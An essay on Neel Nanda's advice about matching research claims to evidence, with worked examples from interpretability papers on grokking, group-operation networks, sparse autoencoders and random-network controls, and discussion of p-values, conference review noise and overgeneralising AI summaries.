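# Neel Nanda on matching claims to evidence in research write-ups

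## What Nanda asks of a research write-up

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how an AI model works by examining its weights, which training produces, and its activations, which the model computes on a given input. Nanda also mentors junior researchers through MATS, an AI alignment training program in which fellows spend about twelve weeks on research under a mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, Nanda has worked with about 60 of them so far.

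In 2025 Nanda published several pieces on how researchers should work and report their findings. He posted *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) on 26 April, opening a sequence that divides a project into stages, from exploring a problem to distilling the results for others. The next post covered mindsets and put truth-seeking first. In May he published *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), his fullest statement on machine learning (ML) write-ups. He followed it in September with a long guide for people entering the field. In his calls for MATS applicants, with deadlines in August and December, he asks for some of the same habits from people who want to work with him.

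Nanda wants authors to state claims only as strongly as the evidence allows and to tell the reader where the evidence is weak. He presents this as an ideal and does not claim to meet it himself, especially in blog posts.

### A few claims and the evidence for them

Nanda thinks a paper should present one to three specific claims that the author believes, support them with rigorous evidence, and give readers a reason to care. A claim is something that could turn out to be false, such as that one method beats the alternatives on a given task by a given metric, or that a technique can fail under certain conditions. He wants anything that doesn't support the claims moved to an appendix or cut.

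He keeps the number of claims small because readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. An author who does not choose those sentences leaves to chance which ones readers remember. The author also has to word them carefully, because most people who remember a claim will not have seen a qualifier on page seven.

Nanda warns that an author who uses this method to look for a great narrative will want to leave out the results that spoil it. So he asks authors to argue against their own case before they write. He wants them to consider whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true, and how a reader might over-update on the result.

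He sums up the attitude as "Inform, not persuade", by which he means that authors should not overclaim or ignore limitations, and should accept less hype in exchange for the respect of the researchers who matter. Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with his statements in the same post that a paper is worth little unless it can convince its reader, and that the primary goal is "genuine persuasion through sound evidence". In a footnote, he softens "convince" to giving enough evidence to shift the reader's beliefs somewhat. These statements are compatible if the slogan means that an author may try to change a reader's mind, but only with evidence that the reader can weigh. Nanda prefers to judge evidence by whether it should update a reader's beliefs rather than by whether it resembles rigorous academic work. If reading a few dataset examples by hand is strong evidence, the author should report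 it and explain why.

Write-ups need the same care in separating new results from earlier work. Nanda's refusal paper, on how chat models decline harmful requests, reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Earlier researchers had already found other concepts represented as directions, and some had loosely tried it for refusal, so the team had to specify that its new contributions were larger effects, more models and tests on downstream tasks. Nanda notes that the same paper can come across as arrogant or as a modest step forward, depending on what the authors present as new.

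### Five kinds of claim

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* lists five forms a claim can take, depending on the strength of the evidence. Alongside the list, Nanda gives only the general principle that stronger statements need more evidence. The requirements below come mostly from the post's advice on experiments.

- An existence proof reports at least one case in which something happens. One trustworthy example is enough, even if the author went looking for it. Nanda's instance is a study of how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence, which showed that self-repair can occur: when researchers disable one component, others make up for it.
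- A systematic claim is that something generally happens, or is common. Hand-picked examples count for little here. The author needs a wide range of contexts, which can mean more models, larger samples and more varied datasets, and should show randomly selected examples alongside any striking ones.
- A hedged claim is that there is compelling, suggestive or tentative evidence for something. Those adjectives are far apart in strength, and the author has to choose the one that fits.
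- A narrow claim is that a method is best for particular situations and a particular objective. It needs a comparison, in those situations, with the strongest alternatives that people would really use.
- A guarantee is that something is always true. Nanda includes it "purely for completeness" and adds that he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

His remark about guarantees fits his wider view that neural networks have some high-level structure people can understand, together with a very long tail of niche heuristics. For practical purposes a researcher can mostly ignore the tail, but not when claiming that a model always does something.

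Nanda introduces the list as a way to adjust the confidence of a claim, but only the hedged form does that. The other four differ in scope: one case, most cases, a named set of cases, and every case. Hedging keeps the statement and lowers the author's stated confidence in it, while narrowing replaces it with a smaller statement. If a broad claim entails a narrower one, the narrower claim is at least as likely to be true, so an author who cannot honestly assert the broad claim may well be able to assert the narrower one without hedging.

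Narrowing a claim and hedging it suit different kinds of doubt. If the result is solid but the author has only tested it in a few settings, narrowing is the better choice. It also makes the claim easier to refute, because a critic can rerun the experiment in those settings. A hedged claim such as "there is suggestive evidence that X beats Y" is much harder to refute, since the evidence may have been suggestive even if X turns out to be worse. But if the result itself is in doubt, because the sample was small or the code might contain a bug, narrowing doesn't remove the doubt and the author needs to hedge.

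Papers and news reports can easily make claims broader than their evidence supports. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported a claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that most neurons are readable. Nanda disputes this claim. The headline is about neural networks in general, but the audit behind it covered only one model, Qwen3-32B.

A claim in a write-up is calibrated if its scope and stated confidence match the evidence given for it, and deciding whether they match takes judgment. In forecasting, calibration can be checked by counting. A forecaster who gives a probability of 80% to each of fifty events is well calibrated if about forty of them happen. Papers are hard to check this way because each makes only one to three claims, usually with no probability attached, and often nobody ever settles whether they were true.

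Replication rates across many papers give a rough measure of how well claims match evidence. Nanda quotes a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology that sorted findings by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Findings at p ≤ .005 replicated 74% of the time, and findings between .005 and .05 only 28% of the time. These rates may not carry over to machine learning, and a failed replication does not prove the original finding false. Still, psychologists who wrote "we show that" about the weaker results claimed more than their field's replication record supported.

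### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell false statements from true ones. The baseline is to ask the model whether each statement is true. In this made-up example, which uses one model and three datasets, the probe averages 0.91 accuracy and the baseline 0.88, and the probe is more accurate than the baseline on each dataset. Here is the result written as each kind of claim.

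| Kind of claim | Wording | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | "In at least one model, a probe can detect false statements better than asking the model does." | Yes, if the gap exceeds noise and the baseline got a fair trial |
| Narrow | "On this model and these three datasets, the probe was more accurate than asking the model (0.91 against 0.88)." | Yes, but "the best method" would not be, with one competitor |
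| Hedged | "There is tentative evidence that probes detect false statements better than asking the model does." | Yes with "tentative", no with "compelling" |
| Systematic | "Probes generally detect false statements better than asking the model does." | No |
| Guarantee | "Probes always detect false statements better than asking the model does." | No |

Noise depends on the number of test statements. Suppose the datasets are equal in size and contain 600 statements in total. If the two methods' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.91 × 0.09/600 + 0.88 × 0.12/600), or about 0.018. The gap of 0.03 is then 1.7 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. With 3,000 statements, the standard error drops to about 0.008 and the gap is 3.8 standard errors, enough to pass even the p < .001 threshold that Nanda suggests for exploratory work. (Both methods judge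 the same statements, so a paired test would be better in practice.) The narrow wording accurately reports what happened at either sample size. But readers will take it to mean that the probe would also do better on new statements of the same kind, and the researcher needs the larger sample to support that claim.

Testing more statements would not strengthen the systematic claim, because the claim needs to be tested on more models, and the researcher has only one. The evidence across datasets is also weak, because the probe would win on all three one time in eight even if the two methods were equally likely to win on each.

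The researcher could also underclaim. "Probes may sometimes be useful" replaces a measured result with a vague statement. A better sentence would state the narrow result with its numbers and hedge only claims that go beyond it, such as a guess that the probe would also win on other models.

### The grokking paper

Nanda applies his scheme to his own 2023 paper on grokking, which is when a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. The task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock face. The first claim was that the team had fully reverse engineered a tiny transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models. The second was that the mechanism forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement.

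Nanda calls the first claim "a general claim, but about a specific model". It covers only a single trained network, but "fully" means that nothing important in that network is left unexplained. To support the claim, the team analyzed the network's weights and activations and also intervened on the network to test the explanation causally. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Nanda described the core of the field in similar terms, as taking a single checkpoint (one saved state of a network) and understanding it, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. He said that once he understood the final network, the account of what happened during training "just fell out".

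The algorithm works by rotation. Each number a gets a place on a circle, at the angle θ_a = 2πka/p for some whole number k. The network multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get the position of their sum, using identities such as

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. Combining several values of k widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others.

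Transformers trained on modular addition don't always learn this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on the same task. Some learned the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock. Others learned a procedure it calls the Pizza, and some learned more complicated procedures or ran several in parallel. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which procedure it learned. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the center at angle (θ_a + θ_b)/2, from which later steps can recover the sum. Its distance from the center is |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|, so the signal is weak when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

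So the broad version is false, but Nanda's claim about his own network still holds. Studying that one network more closely would not have revealed the error.

Nanda made a different kind of mistake in a project on universality, the question of whether different networks learn the same solutions. Before the key experimental results came in, he used theory to derive the algorithm he expected, and he felt very confident in it. Follow-up work found that the networks used a different algorithm from the same branch of mathematics. A narrower claim would not have fixed the error, because he was wrong about the very networks he had studied. He needed less confidence, or an experiment that could tell the two algorithms apart.

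Nanda now claims less for this line of research as a whole. By September 2025 he was telling newcomers not to work on toy models of this kind, because the field already knows the existence claim that such models are sometimes interpretable. He doubted that the more specific insights would carry over to real models. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described his team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering toward problems it could attack directly.

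### Limitations

Nanda wants authors to make a good-faith effort to write down their work's limitations, which here means known gaps in the evidence that affect what a reader should conclude. His reason is that authors know far more about their work than readers do, and readers may miss things. If authors leave these out, he argues, readers cannot have "a calibrated sense of what knowledge they have learned".

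He makes a similar case for full technical detail and published code. Some interpretability methods give completely useless answers when researchers misapply them, and a reader may need a detail the researchers consider trivial in order to tell whether this happened.

Nanda wants authors to test for the flaws they suspect where they can, as well as listing caveats, and this matters more the more surprising the claim is. He starts from a strong presumption that a bold claim is false and looks for flaws. If he finds one that the authors never checked, he generally moves on. If they have already run an experiment that rules it out, he may find the paper very exciting.

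Nanda says limitations belong in the discussion section near the end of the paper, yet he also says he thinks much better of work that acknowledges them "up front". His account of how people read papers supports acknowledging them early. Many people read the abstract and few get to the discussion, so he recommends, only half joking, spending as much time on the abstract as on everything outside the abstract, introduction and figures. He suggests using the last sentence or two of the abstract to say what standard of evidence the work meets, for instance that it is a preliminary step or that it supports using a method in practice. This suggests that a limitation serious enough to change the claim should appear in the claim. In the invented example, saying "we tested one model" on page nine does little to correct a title about language models in general. If the title already names the model,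 the discussion can deal with smaller limitations.

Nanda is unsure whether such candor makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

### Selecting researchers

The application for Nanda's MATS stream tests these habits. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025), applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on a research task and submit a write-up with an executive summary. About 32 go on to a five-week online phase, and about eight of those continue to the full program. Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant picks a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the evidence and analysis clearly. The qualities he values include truth-seeking, skepticism, clear writing, good taste in problems, technical skill and pragmatism. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the next round, with the same two phases and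 similar numbers.

The write-up matters a good deal in this process because Nanda's stream relies heavily on a work task and holds no interviews, as he explained in a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. Few people can establish a strong positive result in twenty hours, so a write-up will often show how its author handles a weak or mixed one. In his guide for newcomers, Nanda says that a negative or inconclusive result with good analysis is much better than a poorly supported positive one, and that he thinks poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are.

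Nanda also lists skepticism among the qualities hiring managers in interpretability look for. They want candidates who can evaluate research critically, above all their own. They also look for a record of finished projects, productivity and engineering skill, and Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers.

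## Common ways interpretability papers claim too much

Interpretability researchers rarely have a known right answer to check an explanation against. A team training an image classifier can count the classifier's mistakes on labeled pictures, but nobody has labels for what a neuron means or which algorithm a set of weights implements. Much of the evidence is qualitative, so researchers can pick the examples that look best. Some methods also produce tidy explanations of systems that have nothing to explain.

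In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a microprocessor whose design is fully known. The results looked reasonable but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Researchers can also test a method on artificial data where they know the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature is understandable. The team made artificial activations by mixing about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200, then trained four kinds of SAE to find the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet three of the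 four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, which the researchers could not have measured on a real model because its true features are unknown.

### Correct predictions from a wrong mechanism

An author who predicts a result and then finds it will be tempted to write that "the network implements this algorithm". The result supports that claim only if other plausible algorithms would have led to a different one. For two candidate algorithms A and B,

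odds after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

If a result is 95% likely under hypothesis A and 90% likely under hypothesis B, observing it raises the odds of A over B by a factor of only about 1.06. Nanda therefore asks for experiments whose results differ a lot depending on which hypothesis is true. He warns that even a complex prediction can come true for the wrong reasons.

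Nanda's own example is the universality project, in which he derived an algorithm from theory before the key results came in. For *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members. Their main network worked on the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

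The proposed algorithm turns each reordering into a matrix and multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, ρ(a) and ρ(b). It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). For the correct c, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The evidence looked strong. The traces for two families of matrices had correlations of 0.77 and 0.51 with the network's output scores and together explained 85% of the variance. The input weights had rank 17 out of a possible 120, exactly what a family of 4 × 4 matrices and one of 1 × 1 matrices would need (16 + 1). The team also extracted the product matrices from the activations. They then ran ablations, which remove part of a model to see whether it matters, and found that removing what the algorithm needed destroyed performance while removing everything else did not reduce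 it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets, for instance by which object lands in a given position. Each neuron helps test whether the answer belongs to a particular class, and the network combines many such tests to identify the answer. The number of classes two reorderings share also correlates with the traces, so the match between traces and output scores could not show which algorithm the network used. The team found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from the 1 × 1 case. The network's error also fell when they replaced its activation function with the absolute value, which the matrix account does not predict. In their acknowledgments, they thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

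Nanda does not name the follow-up work that changed his mind, but this paper fits his description, and so does a later one, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). In it, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue that both earlier teams had noticed real properties of the neurons without fully explaining how the neurons work together. They tested each explanation by writing a program that used it to prove a network's minimum accuracy in less time than trying every input would take. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half.

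Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But they also repeated the coset team's causal experiments on a network that the coset account could not explain, and the results again seemed to support that account, so the experiments had not singled it out. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. By comparison, Nanda's statement that a different explanation "was what was actually occurring" is a little too confident.

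### Working and being worth using

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda argues that a paper claims too much if it recommends a new method just because the method gets decent results. Those results show only that the method works at all. To show that it is worth using, researchers need to beat strong alternatives, but they will naturally spend more time tuning their own method than a dull competitor. Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is especially prone to this mistake. For example, he tells newcomers that anyone promoting a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, needs to show that it beats rewriting the system prompt.

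Nanda's own team compared SAE-based probes with ordinary linear probes. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using both to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly. A probe limited to one SAE feature failed to fit even the training data. Probes with around 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than ordinary probes on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

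The result comes from one task, in which the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect. It doesn't show that SAEs are useless for finding things nobody has thought to look for, and Nanda still recommends them for that. But he tells newcomers that the wave of papers making small improvements to SAEs, some of them his own, was a fad.

Results published by Korznikov and colleagues in 2026 give SAE researchers more reason for caution. Using activations from a real model, Gemma-2-2B, they compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had one component fixed at, or kept close to, random values. If high scores showed that an SAE had learned meaningful features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher.

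| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, as scored by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The paper describes the partly random versions as matching the trained ones. That is fair for editing but generous for the first measure, where the partly random versions leave 21% of the variance unexplained and the trained ones leave 15%. The partly random versions are also less random than a reader might assume from the label, because each still learns its other components, and in one version the feature directions can move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. These results give more reason to doubt the scores than the SAEs. An author can no longer offer a high score on these tests as proof that an SAE has found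 the model's real features.

### Causes that nobody isolated

Papers often report that a method works and then explain why, with much less evidence for the explanation. Nanda recommends removing the parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter.

Nanda's example is RMU, a technique for making a model lose dangerous knowledge. It trains the model so that dangerous text pushes its activations toward a chosen vector. By his account, the researchers first presented the method as relying on a vector that represented a concept. Later work found that a random vector worked just as well. The vector disrupted the model because it was very long, and its direction hardly mattered. The technique still removed knowledge, so a paper that reported only this would have been right. The explanation was wrong, and a control using a random vector of the same length would have shown this.

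Removing parts one at a time can also mislead if the parts duplicate each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, includes a minimal example. An input is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher removes only A by setting it to 0, B still carries the signal and the output doesn't change. The same happens if they remove only B. Someone following Nanda's advice mechanically would conclude that neither component matters.

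If either of two components, A and B, can reproduce a model's behavior perfectly on its own, two teams could each keep one, remove the other, and claim to have found "the" mechanism. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. A better test is to force A to 1 while the input is 0. The real model then outputs 1, but the explanation in which only B matters predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way. Finding the right intervention is much harder in a large network.

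In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a related problem with subspace activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activations from one run into another and watch whether the output changes. They found that the intervention can change the output by switching on a pathway the model was not using for the task. An author who sees the output change can therefore claim that the intervention caused it, but needs further evidence to claim that the model normally stores the relevant information in the copied part.

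### Selected examples

A paper might show six SAE features, each with example sentences that share a clear theme, and conclude that the SAE's features are understandable. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features each. If only 1% had a clear theme, an author would still have more than 700 to choose from.

Nanda wants authors to print random examples next to the striking ones and to explain how they chose their examples. He thinks the best papers combine close reading of examples with measurements over the whole set, since each can reveal mistakes that the other misses.

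Even honestly chosen examples can mislead if they all come from one dataset. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple theme, but when the sentences came from a different dataset, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. Each dataset covers only a small part of possible English, so its top sentences can resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron.

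Showing randomly chosen neurons would not have exposed this illusion, because the problem was the choice of text. A researcher who wants to say what a neuron represents has to try several datasets, and should also look at sentences that activate it weakly, because the top few show only what activates it most strongly.

### Weak and after-the-fact findings

Nanda quotes psychology replication rates from Gordon and colleagues (2021), which were far lower for findings with higher p-values. He concludes that authors shouldn't treat p < .05 as enough to establish a finding, and adds that real effects seldom produce p-values just under that threshold.

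A calculation shows why. Suppose one in ten of the ideas that researchers test is true, and that their experiments reach p < .05 for 80% of real effects. Real effects then land between .01 and .05 about 21% of the time, and nonexistent ones 4% of the time. The share of results in that band that are real is

(0.1 × 0.21) / (0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 37%.

For p-values below .01, the corresponding rates are 59% and 1%, and about 87% of the results are real. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but under many other assumptions weak p-values would still be much less trustworthy than strong ones.

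Interpretability researchers also test many things. If someone checks 1,000 neurons that have nothing to do with a concept, about 50 will pass by chance at p < .05, and about one will pass at Nanda's stricter threshold of .001. Nanda admits that significance tests are rare in machine learning. For most papers, his more basic questions are more useful: how large the sample was, how much the result varies between runs, and how surprised the author would be if the result turned out to be a bug.

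He also wants authors to keep track of which results they predicted and which they interpreted only after seeing them, because results interpreted afterward are weaker evidence. The work on group networks complicates this rule. Nanda had his algorithm before the key results, and it was at best incomplete. Stander and colleagues got the idea of cosets from studying the network's activations, then designed causal experiments to test it. Both teams could point to correct predictions, but neither had an experiment that ruled out the other serious candidates. Recording the order of events stops an author from presenting a late idea as a prediction, but readers still can't tell from that record whether the prediction was hard to get right.

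### Tests on random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance, and they published the result as a warning.

Interpretability researchers can do something similar by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still finds an explanation, the same finding in a trained network means less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to B random versions of the network and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

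p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about .0099. Nanda's threshold of .001 would take at least 999.

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers' test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews. The probes' accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that BERT learned to work out the sentiment, though the trained model's advantage over the random copies did grow in later layers.

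In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with randomized weights. A language model then described a random sample of 100 features from each SAE, and the team measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. As a control, the team gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

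The features themselves differed, however. In randomized models they tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, while in trained models they became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The scores also separated trained from randomized versions better in small models than in large ones. The title is therefore broader than the findings, because it omits the abstract's qualifier "in many settings". An author can still argue that an SAE has found something the model learned, but needs more evidence than a high average score for the descriptions.

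Some findings do hold up when the trained model is compared with randomized versions of it. Probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which other researchers had taken as a sign that such models learn a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested this on a small Pythia model by keeping its word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input, and randomizing the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. By the final layers, the trained model's lead was about 25 times the typical spread among the random versions.

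That result supports the claim that the trained layers hold more readable geographic information than random layers would. It also shows that much of the information was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing would not have revealed. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information to answer questions. Claiming that it does would require an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the answers.

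## Arguments for hedging and the objections to it

Nanda bases his case for cautious claims on how often research goes wrong. He tells newcomers to treat a result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to trust it less the more exciting it is.

### Exciting results are less likely to be true

The argument has two premises. Most results are false by default, because research is hard and mistakes are easy to miss. And false results turn out exciting more often than true ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field produces 100 results, of which 20 are true. Two of the 20 true results are exciting, and so are 24 of the 80 false ones. Then

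P(true | exciting) = 2 / (2 + 24) ≈ 8%,

compared with 20% for results in general.

The conclusion depends on the second premise. In this example, 10% of true results and 30% of false ones are exciting, so learning that a result is exciting divides the odds that it is true by three, whatever they were before. If 80 of the 100 results were true, the same rates would give 8 true exciting results and 6 false ones, so learning that a result is exciting would still lower the probability that it is true, from 80% to 57%. If true and false results were equally likely to be exciting, learning that a result is exciting would not change that probability, even in a field where nearly all results were false.

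Nanda gives no data for the second premise, and its plausibility depends on why a result is exciting. If the result is exciting because it is surprising, the premise makes sense, since a bug can produce almost any result, while real effects have to fit with everything else that is true. But a result can also be exciting because people need it, such as a cheap way to monitor a model for misuse. That need doesn't make the result less likely to be true, except that its authors may want it too much to check it properly.

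The 8% also applies only to results that nobody has checked. Suppose researchers' own tests catch 90% of the false exciting results and reject none of the true ones. That leaves 2 true results and, on average, 2.4 false ones, so an exciting result that survives is true about 45% of the time. The argument therefore supports testing first, because hedging a false result doesn't make it true, and then hedging the results that survive, because a 45% chance of being true is too low to justify writing "we show that".

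Nanda has also estimated that at least 50% of papers are "basically useless due to insufficient skepticism". He doesn't say which papers he has in mind or how he arrived at the number. A paper can be useless in this sense and still be correct, since its authors may have been right without ruling out a boring explanation. Nanda is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

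### Whether overclaiming pays

Nanda also argues that overclaiming is a bad strategy even for someone who only wants to get ahead. He says competent researchers see through exaggeration and think better of candid work, and an author should care most about their opinions.

His experience can't fully support the first premise. He says he finds exaggeration easy to spot, but he only knows about the cases he spotted, because a paper that fooled him would have looked like a good one.

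Nanda says he has received only positive feedback for publishing negative results. But he leads a team at a large lab, and readers tend to assume the team ran its experiments competently. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* he points out that projects also fail through incompetence or bad luck, so readers can't conclude much from a failure unless they have evidence that the researchers were competent. Newcomers have less of that evidence and may get less credit for the same result. They can provide evidence of competence by showing that their method works on a case where it should.

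Besides experts, conference reviewers and hiring committees also affect careers, and some of them know little about interpretability. Nanda says he prefers to do the work he considers most valuable and fit it to reviewers' tastes at the end, if at all, but he acknowledges that he is in a "fortunate position" and that others face real career incentives to publish. One of his reasons against doing a PhD is that pressure to publish can discourage students from admitting limitations. He doesn't know whether admitting them makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

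As a compromise, Nanda advises his mentees to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, package it to suit a conference near the end, and then, before posting the paper publicly, undo any change that made it noticeably worse. How much the packaging matters depends on the changes, which Nanda doesn't specify. Adding some unnecessary citations does little harm, but if mentees strengthen a claim, they have overclaimed to the reviewers, even if they later correct the public copy.

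### The NeurIPS experiment

Nanda says reviewers often favor work that feels novel and exciting, or that doesn't feel too strange or challenge their beliefs. He says rigorous randomized trials have shown this, and cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference.

The conference's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, describe the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They chose 10% of submissions at random and sent two copies of each to separate committees that did not know about the experiment. When the first reviews went out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration.

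| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers that only one of the two committees accepted | 23.0% (203 of 882) |
| The same figure if committees had accepted papers at random | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 14.9% |

The random figure follows from the average acceptance rate of 22.7%, since 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.351. The committees did better than chance, but not by much. A committee recommended a paper for a spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance, 48 times, and in 26 of those cases the other committee rejected it. When the organizers asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline.

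These numbers show that reviewers are inconsistent, but not that they prefer shiny work. If all reviewers shared a preference for shiny papers, both committees would tend to accept the same ones, and the experiment would have found more agreement. To test for the bias, researchers could write modest and bold versions of the same results and randomly assign reviewers to read one or the other. Nanda may be right about reviewers, but he overclaims by his own standard when he says this experiment has shown it.

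Other experienced researchers have a different impression. Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, writes that marginal and boring papers are more likely to be accepted than truly interesting ones. Conferences rejected most of Carlini's award-winning papers at least once, and one of them four times.

Reviewing is so noisy that authors can't learn from experience whether candor lowers their chances of acceptance. If bold wording raised a paper's chances from 25% to 30%, someone would have to submit about 1,250 boldly worded papers and 1,250 candid ones to detect the difference reliably. Researchers' impressions of what reviewers reward are therefore weak evidence, and authors who overclaim to please reviewers give up accuracy for a benefit they have no good way to confirm.

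### Whether readers notice limitations

Nanda also argues that readers need to know a paper's limitations to judge what they have learned from it. But if, as he says, they remember only a few sentences, most of them will forget any caveat outside those sentences.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an AI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion and stronger in the abstract and the conclusions. People who read only the abstract may therefore miss the discussion's more careful wording and any limitations it lists. A single model produced the ratings, and all the journals came from one publisher.

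Many people now get the gist of a paper from an AI summary, and Nanda encourages newcomers to use AI models to skim the literature. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out who or how many it applied to, described a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the same 100 abstracts, between 46 and 93 of the summaries contained one, depending on the model and the prompt.

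In one case, researchers found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in that group.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For full articles, the odds were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts. The phrase "nearly five times more likely" in the study's abstract overstates this difference. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI figure at about 76%, less than twice as high.

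Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did, and a larger sample might well have made that difference significant. All the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Switching to the present tense is also sometimes harmless.

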